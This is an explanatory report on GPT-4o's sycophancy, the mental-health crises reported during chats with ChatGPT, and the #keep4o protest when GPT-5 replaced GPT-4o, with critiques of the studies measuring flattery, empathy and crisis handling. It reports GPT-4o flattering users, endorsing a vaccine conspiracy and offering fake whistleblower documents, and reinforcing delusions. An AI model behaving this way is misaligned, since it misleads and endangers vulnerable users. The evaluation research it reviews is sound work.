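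A more thorough test came in October 2025, when GPT-4o was available only to paying users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) studied how GPT-4o and GPT-5 responded to conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to such ideas. Starting from each of 14 opening messages, it talked to each model for 20 turns, once in the ChatGPT app and once through the API, for a total of 56 conversations.

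Two research assistants graded every reply for four bad behaviours (sycophancy, raising the emotional stakes, reinforcing delusions and giving harmful advice) and four good ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the researchers averaged these ratings per turn.

In one conversation, the simulated user was suspicious of vaccines. GPT-4o, in the app, said that the user was not imagining a conspiracy but "mapping a structural blind spot". It offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about mishandled vaccine vials, then a fake internal response denying everything. This praise is less ridiculous than the praise for the gag gift, but the offer is a bigger problem because the documents could make the user's suspicions seem better supported.

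GPT-4o also suggested outside help in the app, but at the wrong times. Its suggestions were most frequent around the fourth turn and then declined, even though a user who is still pursuing a delusion after 20 turns probably needs help more than one who has just mentioned it. (GPT-5 behaved less badly overall, though it was still sycophantic.)

GPT-4o's bad behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app, and it recommended outside help about one-fortieth as often. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API entry was meant to let developers evaluate the same model that ChatGPT used. If the underlying model was the same, much of the app's better behaviour came from what OpenAI had put around it, such as the system prompt, filters, or the router, which can pass sensitive messages to a different model. The experiment doesn't show which of these was responsible, but it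 suggests that the instructions and software around a model can make a large difference, even if they are as blunt as Jang said.

These results are only indirect evidence about GG. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between May and October, and some of the app's protections may have been new. Kirgis and colleagues ran only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, all with a simulated user. The two graders often disagreed, and the correlation between their scores for individual behaviours was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect. The comparisons between conditions are more convincing than any single score, because the main results were the same with either grader.

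### People in crisis that spring and summer

The *Times* investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In one case, ChatGPT assured a mother in Maine that she could communicate with spirits from another dimension. In another, it told a New York accountant that he was living in a simulated reality. It persuaded Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

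In March 2025, before HH came out, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released tools for detecting emotional patterns in chats. Adler later used them to examine Brooks's conversations. In a sample of 200 messages, the tools marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. OpenAI had not committed to using the tools in practice. The figure describes one man's conversation and cannot be applied to other users, but it shows that software available at the time could have flagged a case like this one.

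The cases do not show which version of GPT-4o caused what, or how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. HH was in general use for only a few days, and some of the trouble began earlier. In March, Altman and other leaders were already receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. HH cannot explain how those conversations started, and some may have begun before GG too.

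The reporters also had no comparison group. Someone who is becoming delusional may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness, and some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis that spring whatever it said to them. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That many people could not all have become ill because of a chatbot. But a chatbot's encouragement could make an existing illness much worse, and the transcripts in several of the reported cases contain plenty of it.

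OpenAI was poorly placed to notice because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet checking conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Public complaints could not fill this gap, since they came from people who recognised HH's praise as flattery and mocked it. A man who believes he has made a historic discovery has no reason to complain that his chatbot agrees, and the people who wrote to Altman in March were delighted.

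### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's two statements contained a long list of reforms. It is possible to check some of them from outside.

| Promise | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Test new models for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI published sycophancy results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | Unverified |
| Let volunteers try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase | Unverified |
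| Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | Unverified |
| Let users choose among several default personalities | Done by November 2025, with options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Mixed |

In July 2025, Georgetown Law tried to establish whether OpenAI had kept its promises but could not. OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged for independent verification. GPT-5's results, published a week later, are good evidence that OpenAI had built a sycophancy test, but they do not show how bad a result would have to be for OpenAI to stop a release.

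OpenAI's promise to block launches addresses the April mistake most directly but is the hardest to check, because the public never sees the updates OpenAI decides not to release. Its effectiveness also depends on what the tests cover. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Tests that use only single questions would miss this problem, however strictly OpenAI applied them.

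OpenAI's record of giving notice of model changes is uneven. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results for GPT-5 through the API with another project's August results for a model with the same name. In August, its bad behaviours outweighed its good ones by about ten to one, and by October the balance had roughly reversed. OpenAI did announce an October update meant to help GPT-5 recognise people in distress, which may account for some of the change. But outsiders could not have told from the model's name alone that its behaviour had changed so much.

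OpenAI had also written in May that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and that it would warn users about changes affecting how they interact with ChatGPT. Three months later it replaced GPT-4o, and many users found out when they opened the app.

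## Who protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and what did they want back?

Users protested in August for several reasons. OpenAI had removed its older models without notice, the software that chose between the new ones had broken down, some subscribers objected to lower usage limits, and many people found GPT-5 curt. Others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within five days OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for paying users and raised their limits. Studies of social media posts suggest that many protesters were emotionally attached to GPT-4o and many objected to having no say in the change, but the people posting were a very small part of ChatGPT's users.

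### What users lost on 7 August

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT at the launch. The release notes, which Willison reproduced, also list GPT-4.5 and o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI described the replacement as "a single auto-switching system". Plus subscribers could still choose between GPT-5 and a slower reasoning version, GPT-5 Thinking, but not any older model.

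OpenAI had a sensible reason for simplifying its model menu. Altman called the old menu a "very confusing mess", according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Willison agreed that it was notoriously bad, and noted that many people had stayed with GPT-4o and so missed a year of progress. A system that chose the model for them could give these people better answers without requiring them to learn what "o4-mini-high" meant. It appealed less to people who already knew the models and had chosen one deliberately.

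The router made these choices, and it failed on the first day. Altman wrote that it was down for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 seemed "way dumber" as a result, so some of the earliest complaints about GPT-5's quality were probably about a temporary fault.

Some users disliked the router even when it worked. Goldman reports that a few told each other OpenAI was using it to deceive them, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a suspicion that it was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that the router might be splitting a single query between models and joining answers that subtly contradicted each other. Neither he nor anyone else outside OpenAI could confirm this, and at launch ChatGPT did not show which model had written an answer.

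*ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* lists a Reddit post titled "no warning, broken memory, lower limits", in which a user complained about limits and blamed GPT-5 for wrecking months of work. Users and reviewers also found GPT-5 curt and less personable, according to Android Authority's *Hooray! ChatGPT Plus brings back legacy models alongside an updated GPT-5 experience* (2025), though their impressions don't establish that its answers were colder.

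Many people had more than one of these grievances. Platformer quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose title accused OpenAI of "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history", which sounds like a customer's complaint about a product. The post also says that GPT-4o had helped the writer through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life".

Another user, quoted by Willison, relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance and roleplay, and said that GPT-5 handled these differently enough to affect their ability to work. It is hard to separate protesters who had lost a companion from those who had lost a piece of software, because a chatbot's tone also matters for work such as drafting a novel's dialogue.

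People also missed models less known for flattery. Platformer reports that some were attached to the persona of o3. On 2 August, five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse for a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recalls that many users of the companion app Replika were distraught in 2023 when the company scaled back its chatbots' romantic behaviour. OpenAI had some warning that removing a familiar chatbot could upset people. At its launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, according to Wu.

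### What OpenAI restored, and when

- **Friday 8 August:** Shortly before noon in California, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers. In a post on X, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said that OpenAI would also double Plus subscribers' GPT-5 limits, show which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on the slower thinking mode by hand.
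- **Saturday 9 and Sunday 10 August:** GPT-4o reappeared for Plus subscribers, but only if they turned on a setting called "Show legacy models".
- **Tuesday 12 August:** OpenAI moved GPT-4o back into the main menu for all paying users and put o3 and GPT-4.1 behind a setting. It kept GPT-4.5 for the more expensive Pro plan because, Altman said, "it costs a lot of GPUs". Users could now set GPT-5 to "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking", and paying users could send GPT-5 Thinking 3,000 messages a week. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement of GPT-4o.

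Platformer dates the promise about GPT-4o to Sunday, probably because the model came back that weekend, but Willison recorded the promise on Friday, within minutes of it being made. VentureBeat's headline *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* is easy to misread. GPT-5 remained the default model, and GPT-4o was included in the menu by default.

Free users, who made up most of ChatGPT's audience, did not get GPT-4o back. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* complained that OpenAI had got people hooked and then put the model behind a paywall. OpenAI may not have planned this, but free users who had grown fond of GPT-4o now had to pay to use it in ChatGPT.

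Nearly all these concessions gave paying users more control, except for a plan to make GPT-5 itself warmer. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was working on this and admitted that failing to keep GPT-4o available for a while had been "a miss", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025). Turley was surprised by how attached people were to GPT-4o.

Turley also promised a schedule for retiring models, and said OpenAI already gave enterprise customers this kind of predictability. The company had understood that businesses need time to adapt when their software changes, but had not thought that people using ChatGPT at home might need it too.

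On Sunday 10 August Altman wrote a longer post about attachment, which Kellogg reproduces almost in full in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*. Altman described the post as his current thinking, not OpenAI's official position. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI had been tracking it for about a year. Although most of the post was about feelings, he described OpenAI's error in practical terms, saying it was a mistake to have suddenly removed models that people "depended on in their workflows".

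Altman did not think attachment was bad in itself. He wrote that many people used ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach, and that OpenAI would be proud if their lives became more satisfying over the years, even if they relied on it heavily. He thought it would be bad if people felt better after each conversation but were "unknowingly" nudged away from their longer-term well-being, or if they wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt they could not. OpenAI would generally treat adults like adults, he wrote, which would sometimes mean pushing back to make sure they were getting what they really wanted.

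The protest could not settle whether GPT-4o was good for the people who wanted it back. People it had helped would sincerely ask for it, as would people it was harming without their noticing. Altman hoped ChatGPT could help by asking users how they were doing on their short-term and long-term goals. Their answers would be better evidence than a protest, though people can misjudge their own progress, especially if a chatbot keeps telling them it is going well.

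An OpenAI employee who posts as roon was more alarmed, and wrote that strange things were happening on a scale that became apparent only when OpenAI tried to remove the model. Roon had received private messages asking for GPT-4o's return, many of which looked like GPT-4o had written them. Another user replied that GPT-4o hadn't written them, and that this was the scary thing. Either way, it is hard to tell how much of a message expresses the sender's own thoughts, which also matters for anyone studying the protest by counting posts.

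### How many protesters were attached to GPT-4o?

Three studies have tried to measure what the protesters cared about. Lai examined English posts on X containing #keep4o, the hashtag that gave the Keep4o movement its name. Wu collected posts in 38 languages under the same hashtag over a much longer period. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared Japanese and English reactions in the first two days, mostly on X and some on Reddit and YouTube.

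| Study | Posts | Period | Who classified them | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 from 381 accounts | 6–14 August 2025 | Two people | 27% |
| Naito | 150 | 8–9 August 2025 | One person and GPT-5 | 38% in English, 78% in Japanese |
| Wu | 61,846 from 6,270 accounts | August 2025 to March 2026 | GPT-4o mini | 37% of posts that gave a reason |

The researchers defined attachment differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Wu's figure also has a smaller base, because only about 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave any reason for keeping GPT-4o.

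In Lai's study, two researchers read every post and marked it for ten themes, such as companionship, loneliness and productivity. They assigned at least one theme to 41% of posts. About 27% expressed what Lai calls relational attachment, in which people treat the model as a companion, and 13% expressed "instrumental dependency", or reliance on it as a tool. Just over 6% expressed both.

Some of the attached users had named their chatbots. One mourned Hugh, "best AI friend and emotional support cryptid", and regretted not being able to say goodbye. Other people wrote about their jobs. One said that GPT-4o had been a partner in their creative business and that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Another had no interest in GPT-5's greater intelligence, writing that "a lot of smart people are assholes."

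Lai's 13% probably overstates how many posts were about work. The researchers marked only 55 posts, under 4% of the total, for productivity, and one for relying on GPT-4o to make decisions. So at least 136 of the 192 posts in the instrumental group were included for some other reason. The most likely reason is a theme called "personal relevance", which covers people who said the model made them feel respected, confident, validated and understood. Lai counts this theme as instrumental, but it is closer to warmth and validation.

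The 27% may be too low for a similar reason. Lai's list of themes puts "reverse tool perception", in which people treat the model as more than a tool and expect it to understand them, under relationships. The researchers marked 489 posts with this theme but only 402 with relational attachment overall, so the overall count must leave out some of the 489. If the theme does belong under relationships, at least a third of the posts expressed attachment.

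These labels also involved a good deal of judgment. The two researchers agreed on about 95% of their decisions, but largely because both left most themes unmarked on most posts. Corrected for chance, their agreement averaged about 0.51. It was higher for companionship, at 0.68, and lower for personal relevance, at 0.35.

Wu's much larger collection suggests a similar mixture. A post could have up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o:

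| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or continuing a relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help with work, study or daily life, and shared history | 11% |

Of the posts that praised GPT-4o's style or answers, 42% also mentioned trust or a relationship. Its friendly manner seems to have mattered partly because people associated it with a particular companion. If so, an equally friendly new model might not have satisfied them.

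Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify all these posts. To check the reasons it assigned, Wu had five language models and one person who had not helped write the instructions label 200 posts. Across the six categories above, agreement among the models ranged from 0.64 to 0.76 on a scale corrected for chance. The person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 for personal help to 0.80 for the lack of a replacement. This is respectable for short, emotional posts in many languages, but one person's reading of 200 posts is a weak check on 57,000. Wu calls these results preliminary.

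Naito's comparison suggests that studies limited to English may miss some of the attachment. Of 74 Japanese posts, 58 (78%) described GPT-4o as something like a partner or friend, or grieved for its personality, compared with 29 of 76 English posts (38%), an odds ratio of almost six. English speakers more often joked, insulted OpenAI or criticised how it was run. Naito put almost a third of the English posts in a category for memes and other things that fitted nowhere else. Without that category, the gap is still wide, at 91% of Japanese posts and 56% of English ones.

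This is weak evidence about how Japanese and American users differ. Naito searched for terms such as "4o" and removed spam, duplicates and posts that looked AI-generated, but does not explain how the 150 posts were chosen from the many thousands available. A post's language does not show which country its writer lives in, and people may use X differently in Japanese. Naito attributes the gap to a more interdependent sense of self in Japan, but did not measure this.

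The coding rules may also have widened the gap. Naito assigned ambiguous posts to the category with "stronger emotional nuance", and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. Naito and GPT-5 disagreed about 27 of the 150 posts, and Naito settled each case. The paper reports their agreement as 0.82 after correcting for chance, but 82% is the rate before any correction. The corrected figure should be lower, probably around 0.7. A difference as large as 78% to 38% could remain even if some posts were miscoded, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

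### Did losing the choice turn complaints into a protest?

Lai noticed that many posts went beyond missing GPT-4o and treated the choice of model as a right. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who yanks away a child's plate. Lai hypothesized that losing the choice had turned individual disappointment into a collective demand for rights. The psychological theory of reactance predicts something like this. It holds that when someone openly restricts people's freedom, they become motivated to win it back.

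To test the idea, Lai searched the posts for words and phrases about lost choice and for words about rights, such as "consent", "democracy" and "user control". Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. Lai also graded posts by how strongly they described the loss:

| Wording about lost choice | Posts | Share with rights language |
|---|---|---|
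| None, or only indirect ("without warning") | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Explicit ("can't choose") | 41 | 14.6% |
| Coercive ("forced", "dictated") | 31 | 51.6% |

The increase comes entirely from the coercive posts. People who plainly said that they could not choose a model were no more likely to mention rights than everyone else. Lai suggests there may be a threshold, and that people start talking about rights once they feel that someone has forced a change on them.

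This is an association within posts from the same nine days, so it cannot show which came first. A user who already believed that technology companies owe their customers a say might well choose the word "forced" because of that belief. Campaigners also copy one another's slogans, so two ideas can appear in the same post without either having led to the other. The results also do not show that a few months' notice would have prevented the protest. Wu found even more posts around the final retirement in 2026, which OpenAI had announced two weeks ahead.

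The 51.6% also represents only 16 of 31 posts, so from sampling error alone the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The uncertainty is actually greater because the posts were not independent. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of Lai's collection, and one wrote 79 posts, so a few angry people could have produced much of the result.

The two word lists may also overlap. Lai meant to keep them separate, but "consent" is an example word for rights and also appears in "removed without consent", an example phrase for coercive wording. If the search counted a post with that phrase in both categories, part of the association between them would come from the shared word.

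Lai also argues that lost choice was linked to rights language but not to grief, though the evidence for this contrast is weak. Words such as "friend", "soul" and "goodbye" appeared in 19.3% of posts that mentioned lost choice and 13.4% of the others. That gap is smaller than the one for rights and could be due to chance, but the margins of error on the two gaps overlap considerably, so people who felt forced may have grieved more too.

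The biggest problem is that Lai's word search found only about 10% of the posts that the two researchers had marked as mentioning lost choice when they read them. Most people had expressed the idea in other words. The comparison group therefore included many posts that did mention lost choice, which could have hidden a stronger association. Alternatively, the search may have picked out the bluntest and angriest posts, making the association look stronger than it was. Using the researchers' own labels would have allowed a better test.

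The accuracy figures Lai published imply that the researchers labeled roughly 660 posts, about 45% of the total, as mentioning a loss of choice, including milder complaints about a sudden change. That is more than the share expressing attachment, on either way of counting it. The link between coercion and rights is only suggestive, but there is good evidence that many of the people posting under #keep4o minded how OpenAI had made the change.

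### What they asked OpenAI to do

The protesters' hashtag was about getting GPT-4o back, but Wu found a wider range of demands. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain its changes, respond to users or take responsibility for the effects, and 42% asked it to restore or keep access to GPT-4o. About a fifth wanted more control over which model they used, and another fifth objected to changes in how the model behaved. Barely 1% asked for refunds, compensation or another remedy.

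Timing partly explains this, since paying users already had GPT-4o for most of Wu's eight months and so had less reason to demand it. But in September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever one the user had selected. To someone who had paid specifically to confide in GPT-4o, this could look like a repeat of the August change. Even in August, *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* said the restored model's answers seemed closer to GPT-5's.

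Wu found that only 2.32% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, such as other companies' chatbots or using GPT-4o through the API. Keep4o was overwhelmingly what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", which means complaining about a worsening service in the hope of improving it, rather than "exit", which means leaving.

Lai offers an explanation. People who believe that their companion consists of its memories and habits can try to recreate it on another service, as some users of the companion app Soulmate did when it shut down. Many Keep4o users thought that theirs depended on GPT-4o itself. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. If Rui can exist only in a model that OpenAI controls, his user can't preserve him by taking the chat history to a competitor, and can only try to persuade OpenAI to keep the model available.

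This fits what people wrote, but the 2.32% is weaker evidence than it looks. People who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting #keep4o, so the hashtag would have missed many of those who left. GPT-4o mini also assigned each post a single main theme, so a post that mentioned a competitor while attacking OpenAI would probably have counted as being about OpenAI. Wu has so far checked only the reasons against human judgment, not the themes or the demands. In 28% of the posts that gave a reason, users said there was no adequate replacement, so many people had evidently thought about alternatives, and some had probably tried them. The posts don't show how many people cancelled their subscriptions.

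### How typical were the protesters?

Wu's 6,270 accounts and Lai's 381 are tiny numbers beside ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users that August. Most people who care about a change to an app never post about it, so these counts do not show how many users missed GPT-4o. The studies therefore describe the most committed protesters, some of whom wrote dozens of posts. OpenAI later described the people who had asked for GPT-4o as "a subset of Plus and Pro users" and said that some had needed more time to move tasks such as creative ideation to another model.

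OpenAI has published one estimate of emotional attachment across all ChatGPT users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), the company estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, and Platformer calculated that 0.15% of them was 1.2 million people.

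OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers users who showed signs of an exclusive attachment that came at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. It does not measure how many users were attached to GPT-4o or minded losing it. Someone who enjoyed GPT-4o's company every evening and still saw their friends should not have counted, however much they missed it, and neither should the creative professional who had lost GPT-4o as a business partner. Many of the people who posted under #keep4o would probably have fallen outside OpenAI's definition.

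The figure also comes from a different period, since OpenAI published it more than two months after the protest, when GPT-5 was the default and only paying users could choose GPT-4o. It covers attachment to ChatGPT as a whole, including GPT-5, and OpenAI did not give a separate figure for GPT-4o users. The share could have been many times higher among subscribers who chose the old model every day. A weekly figure would also miss people who had shown signs of attachment only in earlier weeks.

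OpenAI called the estimate initial and warned that it could change materially. Even a small error rate matters when software searches for something this rare. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those errors would make up about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. It could also have missed people whose attachment didn't show in what they typed.

OpenAI's estimate implies that about 190 times as many people showed signs of an unhealthy attachment in a single week as posted under #keep4o in eight months. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the people whose attachment worried OpenAI never posted under that hashtag. Many people in the campaign objected that OpenAI had changed something they relied on without asking them.

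## Was GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, less flattering, or both?

GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o did. OpenAI, a group of paid evaluators and researchers at Princeton all found this, although the Princeton team still saw plenty of flattery from GPT-5. The evidence that GPT-5 was colder is more mixed. In blind comparisons, people often found GPT-5 more formal and less perceptive about feelings, but they liked the two models about equally overall. One study that scored OpenAI's models for empathy found no significant difference between generations, but it did not test the version of GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o.

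### OpenAI's sycophancy scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, contains two measurements of sycophancy. In the first, an offline evaluation, OpenAI gave each model the same set of messages, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT traffic and could draw out a bad reply, and scored the answers. Lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. GPT-5's fast version, which OpenAI lists as GPT-4o's successor, scored 0.052, and the slower GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.040.

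VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes the change in sycophancy scores as a fall from 14.5% of responses to under 6%. Even if the scores are percentages, they would not apply to ordinary conversations, because the test used messages that could provoke flattery.

The second measurement used real conversations. OpenAI took a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and estimated how many were sycophantic. Compared with the latest GPT-4o, the fast version of GPT-5 produced 69% fewer sycophantic replies for free users and 75% fewer for paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary and did not give the starting rate, so a 75% fall could mean going from eight sycophantic replies in 100 to two, or from eight in 10,000 to two. The comparison was still fair, because OpenAI had withdrawn HH in April and was measuring GPT-5 against the GPT-4o that people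 were using that summer.

After April, OpenAI also added a training signal that directly discouraged sycophancy. It scored GPT-5's replies in conversations typical of ChatGPT for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. This makes the improvement easy to believe but a little harder to interpret, because a model trained on a measure may improve only on what that measure captures. The system card does not explain what counted as sycophantic, who or what did the scoring, or whether training and testing used the same method. If the scoring mainly penalized open praise, GPT-5 might have dropped the compliments but still endorse the plan to mortgage the house.

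Independent testing suggests that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but still sycophantic. When Kirgis and colleagues tested both models with simulated users in the ChatGPT app in October 2025, GPT-4o's bad behaviours were three times as intense as GPT-5's. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply, and it flattered users more often than it pushed back. The simulated users were all drawn to conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience, so GPT-5 probably flattered people less in conversations about everyday topics such as recipes or spreadsheets.

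None of these scores can show whether GPT-5 was colder, because the cold and warm candid replies about the board-game business should get the same sycophancy score.

*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) reports an attempt to measure warmth directly, but the test probably failed because GPT-5 returned almost no text. GPT-5's answers had an average length of 8, against 1,018 for GPT-4o, and scored zero for both warmth and formality. A reasoning model can produce this result if it uses up its permitted length before it starts writing the visible answer. The paper treats GPT-5's zero for warmth, against 0.07 for GPT-4o, as objective support for users' complaints.

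### Did newer models show less empathy?

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. It compared GPT-4o with two smaller models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, all through the API. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts, each with ten messages from a user. Eight concerned mental health, including panic attacks, grief and suicidal thoughts. The other six featured users who treated the chatbot as a companion, including a lonely retiree and a teenager who wanted an AI friend.

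Each model went through each script five times, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. The user's messages stayed the same whatever the model answered. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier conversation into account.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
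| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | under 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large by chance if the models were the same. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The difference in empathy was not significant, and in the mental-health scripts alone the newer models scored slightly higher on empathy.

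Newer models were better at recognising a crisis, but more willing to give advice that the scoring rules reserve for professionals. Both effects were of medium size. In a random pairing of a GPT-5-mini conversation with a GPT-4o conversation, the GPT-5-mini one was 36 percentage points more likely to score higher on crisis recognition than to score lower. GPT-4o had an equally large advantage in avoiding unsafe advice.

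The two models differed much more in some scripts than they did on average. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. With the lonely retiree, who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's barely changed. GPT-4o did better with the user who had panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice against GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

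Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less predictable, and that people remembered its occasional striking insights and forgot the mediocre replies. They also suggest that GPT-4o's tendency to send people to a doctor may have felt caring.

These are guesses, since no users took part in the study. The first also fits the data poorly. GPT-4o varied widely in how well it recognised crises, but its empathy scores were only slightly more spread out than GPT-5-mini's (a standard deviation of 0.73 against 0.63). o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than either model's, yet nobody campaigned to save it. Keeman and Keeman reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which is reasonable but hard to test.

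More fundamentally, the study is weak evidence against the protesters because it tested the wrong model. According to OpenAI's system card, the API offered only GPT-5 Thinking and its smaller versions at launch. GPT-5-mini therefore appears to be the small thinking model, which OpenAI lists as the successor to o4-mini. Most people using GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August used the fast version, which Keeman and Keeman did not test.

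They also gave every model a system prompt that told it to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". They considered this a neutral instruction that would reveal the models' default behaviour. But users were complaining that GPT-5 was colder by default, and telling all three models to be warm would tend to hide that difference.

All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to appear. The scoring defined empathy as attunement to the user's feelings, validating them and reflecting them back. A reply could do all of this and still seem cold because it was short or written as a bulleted list. The scoring software belongs to a company founded by the first author, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians.

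The paper's account of the protest is also unreliable. It says OpenAI temporarily made GPT-4o the default again for paying users, but Altman promised only to let Plus users "choose to continue to use 4o" in his 8 August post, which Willison (2025) reproduced.

The finding about crises is more useful than the one about empathy, because other researchers have found something similar in ChatGPT itself.

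### How GPT-5 handled mental-health conversations

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe two outside comparisons of the models but give no scores for either. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems and that it tailored its advice to the condition, such as depression or an eating disorder, rather than giving a generic recommendation to call a crisis hotline. She called its recommendations "truly beautifully done".

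Keeman and Keeman's scoring rules might have penalised some of the same replies. The rules count specific advice as a risk if a professional should be giving it, whereas Vasan liked GPT-5's detail. Both positions are defensible, because detailed advice helps someone who would never have called the hotline but can harm someone whose symptoms the model has misread. Without the replies, it is impossible to tell whether GPT-5 gave better advice than GPT-5-mini or the two groups simply disagree about how much a chatbot should attempt.

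Vasan found one serious weakness in GPT-5: it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable.

The MIT laboratory that had earlier worked with OpenAI on users' emotional well-being also compared the models. It found that GPT-5 did significantly better in conversations that imitated mental-health crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. This weakness matters because people with that problem may well mention it to the chatbot first.

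Kirgis and colleagues saw both progress and failure in longer conversations. In the app, GPT-5 and GPT-4o recommended outside help about equally often overall, but as conversations went on, GPT-5 did so more often and GPT-4o less often. In one conversation, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital while still typing. GPT-5 responded positively throughout and apparently never questioned the story.

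It is unclear how much of this applies to the GPT-5 that people protested about in August. On 3 October, OpenAI launched an updated default model developed with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, an addition to the system card, the update cut replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. Tests run later in October would have reflected those improvements. If that figure is right, the August version had a lot of room for improvement.

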